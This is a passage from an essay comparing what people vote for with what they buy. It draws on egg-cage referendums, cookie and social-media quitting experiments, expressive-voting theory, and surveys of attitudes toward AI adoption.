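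They then changed the set-up to test possible causes. When they told participants clearly which eggs were in which cookie, the share voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points above the market share of the cage-free snacks. (This figure isn't comparable with the 80 per cent, which describes only the people who bought caged eggs.) The economists found weak support for the idea that people vote against what they buy because they don't realise what they are buying. A thesis on the same experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, reports no strong support for any of the explanations tested.

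The experiment found a larger gap in the small groups, the opposite of what the public-good explanation predicts. In the threshold model, someone who wouldn't pay the extra price to avoid one cheap cookie still supports a ban if three people buy the cheap cookie and each cookie bothers her by at least a third of that price. If thirty people buy it, a thirtieth is enough. If people's feelings are evenly spread and the gap would be 30 points in a very large group, it should be 20 points in the first group and 29 in the second.

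The same result counts against expressive voting, which means voting to affirm a value or identity rather than to change the outcome. One vote is less likely to be decisive in a group of fifty than in a group of five, so participants in the larger group could vote for the kinder option with less risk that their vote would make them pay for it. If people were voting expressively, the gap should also have been larger in the big groups.

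### Reconciling the eggs and the cookies

Both studies found a large gap between votes and purchases, and they disagree mainly about how to explain it. Vukina and colleagues compared places that all voted on one ban and found patterns consistent with the public-good model. Paul and colleagues tested the model more stringently by varying the number of people under the ban, and got results that did not fit it.

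A defender of the model can reply that fifty people are still very few. California's 40 million residents eat twelve billion eggs a year, whereas banning one cookie for fifty people spares almost no hens. Both numbers were so small that participants may not have noticed that one ban would spare ten times as many hens as the other.

This is a reasonable explanation for the missing effect of group size, but it doesn't explain why four out of five buyers of the cheap snack voted for a ban if the bans did almost nothing for hens. They may have thought they were voting on whether anyone should sell such a cookie, in which case the size of the group wouldn't matter. Sagoff would recognise that as a citizen's judgement. Paul and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis, that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote, but only as the one left after the others failed, and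 they didn't test it directly.

Social pressure may also have contributed. Vukina and colleagues report that the cookie experiment gave some support to a bandwagon explanation, in which people conform once they learn how others behave. A vote among five people may feel less private than a vote among fifty, which might explain why the gap was larger in the small groups, but this is a guess.

In a survey described in *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, Lusk told Americans about California's 2008 vote against small cages and asked why people had voted one way and shopped another. About half gave no usable answer. The most common explanation, from 27 per cent of all respondents, was that shoppers hadn't known what they were buying. Another 14 per cent mentioned price, and 8 per cent said something like Sagoff's distinction between consumers and citizens. Hardly anyone mentioned free riding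 or the small effect of a single purchase. People are often wrong about why others act as they do, so these answers don't refute the public-good account, but they are some evidence against the idea that shoppers consciously reason that way.

Ignorance can't easily explain the whole gap in California, though. About 63 per cent of voters supported the 2008 measure, when between 5 and 10 per cent of eggs sold were cage-free. By 2018, after a second campaign, the cage-free share was still only about 15 per cent. Some shoppers may have thought the first law had solved the problem, since from 2015 it gave hens more room without abolishing cages. That law also raised egg prices, by between 14 and 70 per cent according to estimates collected by Vukina and colleagues. The voters who chose a stricter law in 2018 had therefore been paying higher prices for almost four years, though they may not have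 noticed.

The cookie experiment also challenges the assumption in Vukina and colleagues' threshold model that, after a ban, everyone who used to buy the cheap eggs buys cage-free ones instead. Lusk reports that between 22 and 43 per cent of cookie buyers, depending on the version of the experiment, bought none after the ban. It is easier to give up cookies than eggs, but the model leaves out the losses to people who stop buying and to the farmers who used to supply them.

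### Bottles, donations and modified food

In Michigan, which voted for bottle deposits in 1976, the gap was about as wide as in California. The share of votes for deposits exceeded the share of returnable containers by at least 49 percentage points for beer and at least 39 for soft drinks.

Some people will support a law but won't donate to the same cause. In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) presented hypothetical causes to more than 3,500 people, who could support government action, donate their own money, or do both. Most chose both. Nearly 20 per cent said they would vote for a law but wouldn't donate.

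That 20 per cent could be in Sen's isolation paradox, but the reasons they gave suggest that many weren't. Norwood says in AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is* that most of them wanted something done but wanted somebody else to pay. Others thought the government would do the job better than a charity, or that taxes were a more practical way to raise the money. Someone who supports a law because she expects others to bear its cost isn't showing that she would pay her share.

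Surveys about food have often found a similar split. Alphonce, Alfnes and Sharma (2013) describe a study in which some people supported a ban on pesticides but wouldn't pay extra for food grown without them.

On genetically modified food, by contrast, people's preferences as shoppers and as voters mostly agree. Carlsson, Frykblom and Lagerkvist (2007) asked Swedish consumers about avoiding it by reading a label and about banning it, and found no difference between the two preferences, according to Vukina and colleagues. Waterfield, Kaplan and Zilberman (2020), in *Willingness to Pay versus Willingness to Vote*, compared what people would pay to avoid such food with their support for regulating it. The two were consistent for most respondents, but people with low incomes and people unsure whether the food was safe supported regulation more strongly than their willingness to pay would suggest.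 The gap among people with low incomes isn't surprising, because they may care as much as richer shoppers but have less to spend.

The public-good account can explain why the gap is small here. Someone who worries about eating modified food can protect herself by reading the label, so a ban gives her little that she couldn't already buy. She can't protect hens that way if she worries about them. On this account, we should expect a wide gap only when what people want depends on what everyone else buys.

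Not all the evidence fits this pattern. The Swedish team also studied battery cages, and Vukina and colleagues report that it found no statistically significant difference between people's willingness to pay through a market solution and through regulation. But that study relied on what people said they would pay, and they may have exaggerated. The economists Lai and Yue compared experiments with supermarket records and found that shoppers paid significantly less for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs than the experiments had suggested. If a survey overstates what people will pay in a shop, it will make the gap between buying and voting look too small.

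Surveys can also be wrong about how people will vote. Before California's 2012 referendum on labels for genetically engineered food, McFadden (2013) found that residents said they would accept food costs up to 13.8 per cent higher, on average, for a mandatory label. The measure lost, probably in part because of opposition advertising. Studies that compare two hypothetical answers therefore deserve less trust than those that use real ballots or real cookies.

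Occasionally the gap runs the other way. Lusk's *A vote buy behavior gap* describes a study in which people's private choices suggested stronger preferences than their support for a ban did. Someone can refuse to buy a product and still think other people should be free to buy it.

### Paying everyone to quit Instagram

An egg buyer who switches to cage-free eggs pays a little more but isn't left out of anything. People who stay off social media, however, may suffer because everyone else has joined. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this could keep people using platforms they wish didn't exist.

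They ran the experiment with American college students in the summer of 2023. First they asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They said that a computer would generate an offer for a student chosen at random. If the offer was higher than her minimum, she would receive the full offer for quitting, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

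The economists then described a much larger study, in which they would ask every participating student at the university to quit. Each student said how much she would need to be paid to quit in that study. Finally, she chose between leaving things as they were and having all the participating students quit, including her. The economists promised to pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so she could consider only her own interests.

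| For users of each platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to quit if researchers also ask the others | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

Most students had to be paid to leave the platforms, but the average user of each would have paid for a campus where none of the participants used it. An economist who saw only the first row, which shows the payments needed to leave, would conclude that both platforms made their users better off.

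Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a product market trap, meaning a market in which people use a product but would prefer that it didn't exist. To put it in symbols, let $X$ be the share of other people who use a free platform. Write $u(1,X)$ for how well off someone is if she uses it too, and $u(0,X)$ for how well off she is if she doesn't. Set her position when nobody uses it at zero. She is in a trap if

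$$u(0,X) < u(1,X) < 0.$$

Using the platform leaves her worse off than if it had never existed, but staying off while others use it is even worse. On this reading of the TikTok averages, the typical user is $24 worse off than with no platform, and quitting alone would leave her another $55 worse off, for a total of $79. The same sum for Instagram is $53. These figures are rough because the students were valuing a month without the other participants rather than a world without the app.

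A product market trap differs from the threshold model because each new user makes staying away more unpleasant. In the threshold model, each purchase harms buyers and non-buyers equally, so other people's purchases give nobody a new reason to buy. The students who didn't use the platforms were also willing to pay for others to quit, on average $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 students.

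The economists asked users who wanted a world without Instagram why they still used it, and 76 per cent mentioned a fear of missing out. For TikTok, 40 per cent mentioned this fear and 33 per cent described something like addiction. An addicted user might want everyone to quit because that would help her stop, so her wish for a world without the app need not depend only on what her friends do.

For comparison, the economists asked a separate group of students about navigation apps such as Google Maps. Those students wanted to keep the apps even when the choice applied to everyone, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them. This makes it less likely that the questions pushed people towards banning things.

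Some results are harder to interpret because the evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok when judged by willingness to pay, but stronger for Instagram when judged by what users said. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, most TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit for a month, but only a third would prefer a world without the platform. Fewer than half of Instagram users would pay, but a majority would prefer a world without it. The median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to accept everyone quitting, though the average amount was negative because some students disliked Instagram intensely. Across individuals, the two measures agree reasonably well.

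The economists also asked users to rank quitting alone, everyone quitting, and nobody quitting. Everyone quitting was the most popular, but 33 per cent of TikTok users and 29 per cent of Instagram users put quitting alone first. These users could already have quit for free, so either they lacked the willpower or they hadn't thought very hard about a question with no money at stake.

The samples were also selective. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may have valued the platforms more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. Nearly three quarters of the users in the final samples were women.

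The mass deactivation never happened, either. The economists had said they would carry it out at any university where they recruited more than two thirds of the students, but they didn't reach that share anywhere. They had little chance of reaching it, because the company that recruited the participants had registered on average only 7 per cent of undergraduates at those colleges. Students in the Instagram survey didn't know this and put the chance at about 45 per cent on average, so they had some reason to answer carefully. But nobody paid to make a campus quit, and the economists admit that their wording may have come close to deception.

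They also asked 500 Americans about other products that people may buy partly to keep up with one another. Of those who owned a luxury brand, 44 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Among iPhone owners, 91 per cent wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. These answers had no consequences for the respondents, and an owner might want fewer releases because she is tired of hearing about them. She might also buy each new model when it comes out, and someone judging by Apple's sales figures would then conclude that she wanted it.

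## Is a vote better evidence of what people want than a purchase?

Californians voted to ban most of the eggs they were buying. Someone could accept this and still trust the purchases more than the vote. They might argue that people find out what they really want when they have to pay for it. A shopper who buys a dozen eggs gives up $3 and gets the eggs, while a voter gives up a few minutes and will almost certainly not change whether the ban passes.

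*Individual choice in voting and the market* (Buchanan, 1954) compares idealised forms of voting and buying, and mostly favours buying. A shopper who picks a rye loaf knows she will get it, whereas a voter has to choose without knowing what everyone else will do. The shopper also lives with her own mistake, while the voter shares responsibility with thousands of others, so she may not feel much of it and has little reason to think hard about her choice.

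A shopper can also buy two loaves from one bakery and one from the other, and change the mix when prices change, while a voter can only say yes or no. Shoppers don't overrule each other, either. If sixty people buy white bread and forty buy rye, all hundred get what they chose, but if they vote the same way on which bread the town may sell, the forty who chose rye can't buy it.

Buchanan saw two other differences, which favour the market less clearly. A voter knows she is helping to decide for the whole group, and may therefore rank the options differently. Each voter also has one vote, while some shoppers have far more to spend than others. He suggested that people who dislike this inequality might do better to redistribute income than to replace markets with votes.

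His argument is strong for rye and white bread, because one person buying rye doesn't stop another from buying white. It is weaker for the survival of the last human-run bakery. If most customers leave and the bakery closes, the remaining customers lose it just as surely as if the town had outvoted them. The customers who leave also can't be any more certain of that outcome than voters are of an election's result.

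### A tenth of a cent

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky turned the point about responsibility into a theory of expressive voting in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They compared voters to football fans, who cheer because they support their team, not because they expect their shouts to win the match. Brennan and Lomasky argued that people often vote for similar reasons.

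Suppose a ban on AI-run firms would cost a voter $1,000 in higher prices. Write $q$ for the chance that her vote decides the result, $b$ for what she would gain from the ban, $c$ for what it would cost her, and $e$ for the satisfaction she gets from voting yes rather than no, whatever the result. If we measure everything in money, she votes yes when

$$e + q(b-c) > 0.$$

If she gains nothing from the ban itself and her chance of deciding the result is one in a million, a yes vote costs her an average of $1,000 divided by a million, or a tenth of a cent. Even a slight wish to stand up for the baker outweighs that. If her choice settled the matter, as it does when she buys a loaf, that wish would have to be worth more than $1,000. Vukina and colleagues note that in models of this kind, when the electorate is large enough, it is sensible to vote for a change that would leave the voter worse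 off. In the extreme case, a ban could pass with 70 per cent of the vote even though none of its supporters would have accepted the cost if the decision had been theirs alone.

But a resident who votes *no* to save $1,000 also gains only a tenth of a cent on average. So if Brennan and Lomasky are right, self-interest barely explains the *no* votes either. Some of those voters may want to support free enterprise, and others may just be annoyed by the people campaigning for the ban. We can't assume that they voted *no* because of the cost.

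Sagoff, who wanted votes to express what citizens judge right, should welcome the tiny chance that any one vote decides the result. It removes nearly all of a voter's private stake, much as we bar jurors from having a financial stake in the verdict. Her vote can then show what she judges best, but not how much she would sacrifice for it, because someone who would give up $1,000 casts the same ballot as someone who would give up $1. It also doesn't show that she has judged anything, since people can vote for a side as fans cheer for a team, without having reasons.

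Some voters may be trying to change the result after all. Suppose a woman believes that the ban, after all its costs, would leave two million other people $50 better off each. That is $100 million in total, so a one-in-a-million chance that her vote brings it about is worth $100 to them. If she gives strangers' gains a hundredth of the weight of her own, her vote is worth $1 to her, a thousand times its expected cost. People do seem to vote with others in mind. *Altruism and Voting* cites considerable evidence that concern about the state of the economy explains votes better than people's own finances do. This voter is trying to change the result, but the $1,000 the ban would cost her hardly affects her decision, so we still can't infer from her vote what she would pay.

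The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. Suppose 10,000 other people vote in the bakery town, each equally likely to vote yes or no. The chance of a tie, which her vote would break, is about 1 in 125, so a yes vote for the $1,000 ban costs her $8 on average. If each of the others has a 55 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie is less than one in a trillion. She doesn't know exactly how her neighbours lean, so the true chance is between the two. A yes vote in a small, close referendum is therefore better evidence of willingness to pay than one in a statewide landslide.

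### Elections in the laboratory

Economists can test this theory by varying the chance that a vote decides the outcome, or by asking voters what they think that chance is. In *Voting when money and morals conflict*, Tyran (2004) had participants vote on a proposal to tax everyone in the experiment and donate the revenue, and compared their votes with how they expected others to vote.

If people vote for good causes because a yes vote is unlikely to cost them money, those who expect the proposal to fail badly should be happy to vote yes, since they can support the charity and keep their money. Tyran found that this theory did not explain the votes. People tended to vote yes when they expected others to do so. The working-paper version of *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* reports that expressive voting was common, but that expectations seemed to change its benefits rather than its costs.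 Perhaps people find it more satisfying to support a charity when others do too.

In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) reached a result closer to Brennan and Lomasky's. Participants voted for either an option that served their own interests or one that was morally more appealing. As Morton and Tyran describe, the experiment varied the probability that a participant's vote would decide the result. The evidence fitted the hypothesis that the more ethical option does better when each vote is less likely to be decisive.

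Feddersen and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this: the arithmetic above and the difference in who votes. If voting takes a dollar's worth of time, a selfish resident who would lose $1,000 from a ban votes only if her chance of deciding the result is better than one in a thousand, while someone who gets $2 of satisfaction from doing the right thing votes anyway. People who enjoy voting ethically may therefore be overrepresented among voters in a large election, even if they are a small part of the population.

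In *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, Tyran and Wagner (2016) reviewed the experiments and found mixed evidence that people vote expressively because a single vote is unlikely to change the outcome. The wider gap in the small groups of the cookie experiment also counts against this idea. People may well care about the act of voting, but the experiments don't justify treating every vote for a good cause as a gesture that its supporter would take back if she had to give something up for it.

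### Did Californians notice the price?

If voters discounted the cost of a ban by a factor of a million, small differences in that cost shouldn't affect how they vote. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, tested this using California's 2018 vote on caged eggs. For each of 19,061 precincts, he estimated how much the ban would cost a typical buyer of ordinary eggs. Cage-free eggs cost $1.06 more per dozen on average, but the median buyer would pay only about 11 cents more for them as a shopper. The ban would cost her the difference, about 95 cents a dozen, or roughly $23 a year if she bought 24 dozen.

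At first Woolley found no relation between the vote and what the ban would cost ordinary buyers. But places where shoppers like premium food may have both more expensive cage-free eggs and more sympathy for hens, which would hide any effect of the price. So he used only price differences that came from the stocking habits of each area's supermarket chains. Ordinary buyers' estimated support for the ban was about 1.6 percentage points lower where it would cost them an extra dollar a year.

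A dollar discounted by a million is a ten-thousandth of a cent, and it is hard to believe that anyone would change her vote for that. Either these voters behaved as if their votes would count, or they were expressing annoyance about food prices. In both cases the cost affected their votes, which would hardly happen if people ignored outcomes they were unlikely to bring about.

This result should be treated with some caution, because supermarket chains may choose to open where people already care about hens. In that case, the method doesn't fully separate the effect of prices from the effect of people's sympathies. Some of the data on residents also look wrong. In Woolley's summary statistics, the average share of people in a precinct with a bachelor's degree is 1.5 per cent, while the true figure for California is about a third.

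Woolley also used the votes to estimate how much people valued the ban. If support falls as the cost rises, we can work out the cost at which a precinct would split evenly and treat it as the most its median voter would pay. He estimated that the median voter valued the ban at about $20 a year, including about $17 for the improvement in other people's purchases, which she couldn't have bought in a shop. The model implied that 64 per cent of Californians gained on balance, close to the 63 per cent who he reports voted yes.

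The $17 assumes that people get no satisfaction from the act of voting yes. Woolley says that if they do, it is an upper limit on what they would pay for the hens. We can see how much this could matter by rearranging the earlier condition. She votes yes when

$$c < b + \frac{e}{q}.$$

An economist who measures the highest cost a voter would accept will get $b + e/q$, not $b$. If the voter's chance of deciding the outcome, $q$, is one in a million and she gets a thousandth of a cent of satisfaction from voting yes, $e/q$ is $10. More than half of the $17 could therefore come from a feeling too small to notice. If she votes as though she alone decides, $q$ is effectively one, and the same feeling adds only a thousandth of a cent. The response to prices makes the second case more plausible, but Woolley's data can't rule out a mixture of the two.

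### What would people take to bring back cages?

Researchers can also ask voters for a price directly. In *Willingness to Accept to reduce animal welfare by removing the ban*, Sakeni, Penn and colleagues (2025) surveyed consumers in California, Massachusetts and Nevada after bird flu had pushed up egg prices. They asked how much consumers would need to save to support repealing their state's ban on caged eggs. On average, they wanted to save between $1.71 and $1.85, or 37 to 39 per cent of the price.

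Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey with 3,000 responses. People read that their state required cage-free eggs to protect the hens' well-being, then said how much they would have to save to vote for repeal. No saving would be enough, said 32.5 per cent. The researchers asked this group to guess how other residents would answer and included the guesses in the main averages, which therefore partly measure how the law's firmest supporters expected other residents to answer.

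A later master's thesis on the same question, *Willingness to Accept to Reduce Animal Welfare by Removing the Ban* (Sakeni, 2025), gives averages about a third lower.

| Saving needed per dozen | California | Massachusetts | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, with the guesses | $1.71 | $1.76 | $1.85 |
| Conference paper, without them | $1.34 | $1.33 | $1.57 |
| Thesis | $1.12 | $1.07 | $1.27 |

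Even the thesis's figures are at least a quarter of what people paid for eggs. Cage-free production costs farmers 8 to 19 per cent more, according to the research that Faunalytics cites, so farmers couldn't cut prices by a quarter. Both versions of the study conclude that the states should keep their bans.

But a referendum's result depends on how many voters would accept the saving, not on the average amount they want. If half the voters would accept 50 cents and the rest want $3, the average is $1.75, yet a saving of slightly over 50 cents might be nearly enough to pass the repeal. If a third of voters would refuse at any price, though, the repeal needs the support of about 74 per cent of the others.

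The survey also asked people to imagine much higher egg prices. For Californians, the price rose 77 per cent, from $4.58 to $8.11, and the average saving they wanted doubled, from $1.71 to $3.41. This is strange if the money is meant to make up for the harm to hens, because a cage is no worse for a hen when eggs are expensive. Many people may have picked a percentage that sounded fair rather than an amount based on a settled value. I would trust the refusals more than the dollar figures, though refusing a hypothetical saving also costs people nothing.

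Woolley's 11 cents is for one shopper's own eggs, while the $1.12 is for a change to every egg in the state, so the gap between them doesn't show that people value hens ten times as much when they vote. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

### Uninformed voters and poorer buyers

Many voters may not bother to study a measure. A shopper who chooses a bad loaf finds out when she eats it and can buy a different one the next day, so her purchases have an advantage as evidence of which bread she wants.

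But a shopper can't learn from eating breakfast how a hen lived or who manages the bakery. Concern that shoppers misunderstand the labels partly prompted the survey of egg buyers in *Do consumers really know what cage free is and what it entails*. In the repeal survey, people guessed that around 60 per cent of farmed animals live in large industrial operations, while Faunalytics puts the true figure at 99 per cent. Those who knew more about this wanted a bigger saving before they would vote for repeal, so ignorance seems, if anything, to have made people value the ban less.

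According to Woolley, the official guide sent to every registered voter in California before the 2018 election also warned about the cost, under the headline "Consumer Prices Likely to Increase". Shoppers see no comparable notice about cages when they buy eggs.

A more serious worry is that comfortable voters may support measures that poorer people can less easily afford. Paying about $34 a year more for eggs takes 0.17 per cent of an income of $20,000, but only 0.017 per cent of an income of $200,000. In a simulated shopping exercise with over 2,000 American egg consumers, Lusk (2018) found that removing the cheaper conventional eggs would significantly raise the share who bought no eggs.

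Poorer people may want the ban too, as low-income respondents supported regulation in the survey on modified food. The majority could also use taxes to compensate poorer households for higher prices. If it refuses, we may doubt how much its members would themselves give up for the hens. But the objection is mainly about whether the majority should get its way, not what it wants.

### Dollars and heads

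Sales figures give the most weight to whoever spends the most. Suppose nine villagers would each pay $20 to keep the human-run bakery, and a landowner would pay $300 to have an AI-run one in its place. The landowner would outbid the villagers by $300 to $180 but lose a vote by nine to one. His offer may be larger only because he has more money. If each villager earns $20,000 and he earns $1 million, they are offering 0.1 per cent of their incomes and he is offering 0.03 per cent of his.

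Votes have the opposite fault, because they don't measure how much people care. If six villagers would each pay $1 to close the bakery and four would each pay $500 to save it, a vote would close it. Anderson and Tollison (1988) remarked that economists had studied voting at length but had made little effort to explain why votes have no price. If votes were for sale, the four could buy the two more they need, and all ten might be happier with the result. But in the first village, the landowner could buy five votes for a little over $20 each and get his AI-run bakery.

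A firm forecasting its sales should count dollars, because that is what it will receive. But the man with the sales figures says that "people" wanted the human-run firms to close, which is a claim about how many residents wanted it. A large household that buys ten loaves a week counts ten times as much in those figures as a pensioner who buys one, but it doesn't have ten times as many people. An equal vote therefore has an advantage as evidence for this claim, whether or not the shoppers had the outcome in mind.

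### Putting a price on the ballot

A ballot could state what a measure would cost: "This measure would raise the average household's costs by $1,000 a year." That would help voters who hadn't thought about the cost, but each voter would still have almost no chance of deciding the result, so voting yes would add almost nothing to that voter's expected costs.

The ballot could instead list several prices and ask for a yes or no at each. The ban would take effect only if officials expected it to cost less than the highest price a majority had accepted. This is close to what the repeal survey did, except that the answers would change the law. We would learn how quickly support falls as the cost rises, which a single yes-or-no vote doesn't show.

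Deliberation in a small group also makes each vote more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose the town draws 25 residents by lot, gives them evidence and a few weekends to argue, and lets them decide on the ban. If the other 24 are each equally likely to vote either way, a member has about a one in six chance of casting the deciding vote, so supporting a ban that would cost her $1,000 costs her $161 on average. That gives her a good reason to read the evidence. She may also have to explain her view to people who disagree, as Sagoff wanted citizens to do, though she may find it harder to tell them that she just wants cheap bread.

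A group of 25 can easily differ from the town. If 45 per cent of residents favour a ban, a random group of 25 will contain a majority in favour about three times in ten, compared with only about once in eighty for a group of 501. In the larger group, each member's chance of deciding an evenly balanced vote would drop to about 1 in 28. Voting for the $1,000 ban would then cost a member $36 on average, so she would still have a reason to ask whether the town's bakeries were worth it.

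## What do people buy, use and say when the maker is an AI?

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied whether parents buy AI because they think it is good for their children or because they fear that other children will get ahead. In spring 2025, they asked 993 American parents how much money they would give up to get their teenager a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, and then whether they would prefer that no student could use AI at all. Three of these economists had also worked on the experiment that tested how much students would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram.

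### Bidding for a subscription

Each parent named the most money she would give up for the subscription, which was worth $60, and the economists drew a sum at random. If her figure was higher than the sum, she got the subscription. Otherwise, she got the money.

As with the offers to quit TikTok, she does best under these rules by answering honestly. Suppose the subscription is worth $20 to her. If she says $35 and the draw is $30, she gets the subscription when she would rather have had the $30. If she says $10 and the draw is $12, she gets $12 instead of a subscription worth $20 to her.

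Each parent made four bids, one each for the cases in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in her state used AI. The bid for the share closest to the true one counted. Bids rose by an average of $1.83 for every 10 percentage points, or about $11 (more than 60 per cent) from the lowest share to the highest.

All the parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they are using it. About half also read about a field experiment in which high-school students with access to AI later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. Reading about this risk led parents to believe, on average, that AI harmed such skills, while the others still thought it helped.

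Learning about the risk clearly worried some parents but hardly changed their bids. Parents who knew about it bid 36 cents less on average, a difference that could easily be chance, though the data can't rule out a fall of about $2.50. But 57 per cent of them preferred that no student use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents.

Nearly half of the sample, 458 parents, preferred a ban but let their own child use AI at least occasionally. When the economists asked them why, the most common type of answer, given by about a fifth, was social pressure, such as a fear that their child would fall behind. Other parents said that they restricted their child's use, allowed it only outside schoolwork, or had no control over it. A mother who lets her son make pictures with AI but wants it kept out of school isn't acting against her own view, so fewer than 458 parents had the conflict the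 economists had in mind.

### Did popularity make AI look better?

Parents might also bid more when AI is popular because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. If so, they should support a ban less when more teenagers use AI. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two further experiments.

In the first test, 200 parents imagined that either 20 or 80 per cent of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was about 2 points higher in the 80 per cent group. With so few parents, the true difference could plausibly have been anything from 11 points lower to 16 points higher, so the test doesn't show whether imagining wider use raises or lowers support.

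The second gave 674 parents real figures from the economists' earlier surveys. Some learned that about 40 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI, others that about 80 per cent did. Support for a ban differed by 3 points between the groups, and their ratings of the AI product differed by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant. There was also no statistically significant increase in how important parents who saw the higher figure thought AI literacy was for their child's future.

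This makes it less likely that parents were learning about quality from one another. But seeing the real figures moved parents' estimates of teenage use by only 15 points. At the rate found in the main experiment, a change of that size would raise bids by about $2.75, so any effect on their view of the product might have been too small to detect.

The main experiment has other limits. Only half of the people who tried the comprehension question passed it, and the economists excluded the rest. Only one participant in a hundred received anything from the bidding. The question about a ban had no consequences, so some of the 57 per cent might have answered differently if they had to give something up under a ban.

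The pressure on parents also came from competition between children for grades. People who buy bread face no similar pressure, but the owner of a human-run bakery might if his competitors cut costs by handing management to AI systems. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that firms may invest in AI for a similar reason, even when the investment won't be profitable.

### Using AI and worrying about it

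Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 49 per cent used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. People were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves.

| Expected effect of AI over 20 years | Negative | Positive |
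|---|---|---|
| On society | 40% | 16% |
| On the respondent personally | 31% | 23% |

In the same survey, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly.

These figures may describe largely different people, so they don't show that Americans use something they disapprove of. The 49 per cent who use chatbots and the 40 per cent who expect harm to society could be entirely separate groups, because the two figures add up to less than 100. The 63 per cent who think AI is moving too fast must overlap with the users, but the totals guarantee an overlap of only 12 per cent of adults.

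Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults and reports results for AI users separately. Among people who used AI every day, 48 per cent said they were worried about it, close to the half of all adults who said so. Since 72 per cent of the sample had used a major AI tool and 59 per cent wanted strict regulation, both must be true of at least 31 per cent. The sample came from an online panel rather than a random draw, so it may have included too many people who are comfortable with technology. People can also want strict rules for AI without wanting it gone.

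Some of this use wasn't the user's own choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Any preference revealed by that use would be their employer's.

But many people find chatbots useful. In Pew's February survey, 30 per cent of all adults, or about three in five chatbot users, said that chatbots helped their productivity. Only 5 per cent said that chatbots hurt it.

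Young adults have become more worried about AI even though they are among its heaviest users. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share of adults under 30 who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in June 2026. Among all adults, the share was 52 per cent and had barely moved since 2023. In June 2026, 71 per cent of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

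An older experiment suggests that using AI doesn't in itself make people dislike it. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three work tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged half of them to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. The encouraged group came away more positive about AI and less keen on government limits. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, perhaps because they saw that the tool would help them but might harm other workers. The survey took about half an hour, and people may feel differently after using AI at work for three years.

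### Should anyone build it, and would you use it?

Someone who says that nobody should build an AI teacher but that she would use one resembles the voters who banned the eggs they bought. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about ten imagined AI systems, both whether they should be built and whether the person would use them. Each person considered five systems, which either did a human job or gave health advice.

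The study scored yes as 1 and no as −1. Since 100 people considered the five jobs, we can calculate how many said yes from the average scores.

| AI system | Said someone should develop it | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83 | 89 |
| Telemarketer | 63 | 46 |
| Benefits interviewer | 58 | 61 |
| Lawyer | 52 | 56 |
| Primary-school teacher | 38 | 43 |

At least five people would use an AI teacher they thought nobody should develop. This gap of five answers in a hundred could be chance, and it is much smaller than the 47-point gap in California's egg vote. It may be small partly because Mun and colleagues never mentioned a price, whereas the threshold model depends on how much the cheaper product saves. A parent might answer differently if the AI school charged half as much as the one with human teachers.

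For the health systems, by contrast, people were more permissive as citizens than as consumers. About 81 per cent thought someone should develop a personalised lifestyle coach, but only 70 per cent would use it.

Participants' reasons varied with the job. For IT support, 91 per cent of the explanations mentioned costs or benefits. For the AI teacher, 30 per cent cited a rule or something wrong with the act itself, the highest share for any system. One participant wrote that people need human interaction to learn properly. Another would turn against the AI teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money, which is much closer to an objection to school management than to the quality of the lessons.

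### Paying to punish people who used AI

Disapproving of AI in a survey costs nothing. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) measured such disapproval in money. One group of people counted small pictures in five grids, such as frogs scattered among broccoli, and could earn a £1 bonus. Some of them could click a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct.

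A second group of 491 people, from a representative British sample, then received 40p each. They could keep it or spend some of it to destroy another person's bonus, and each penny they spent destroyed 5p. They gained nothing by doing so. On average, they destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of someone who had used the model for all five grids, and less when the person had used it less.

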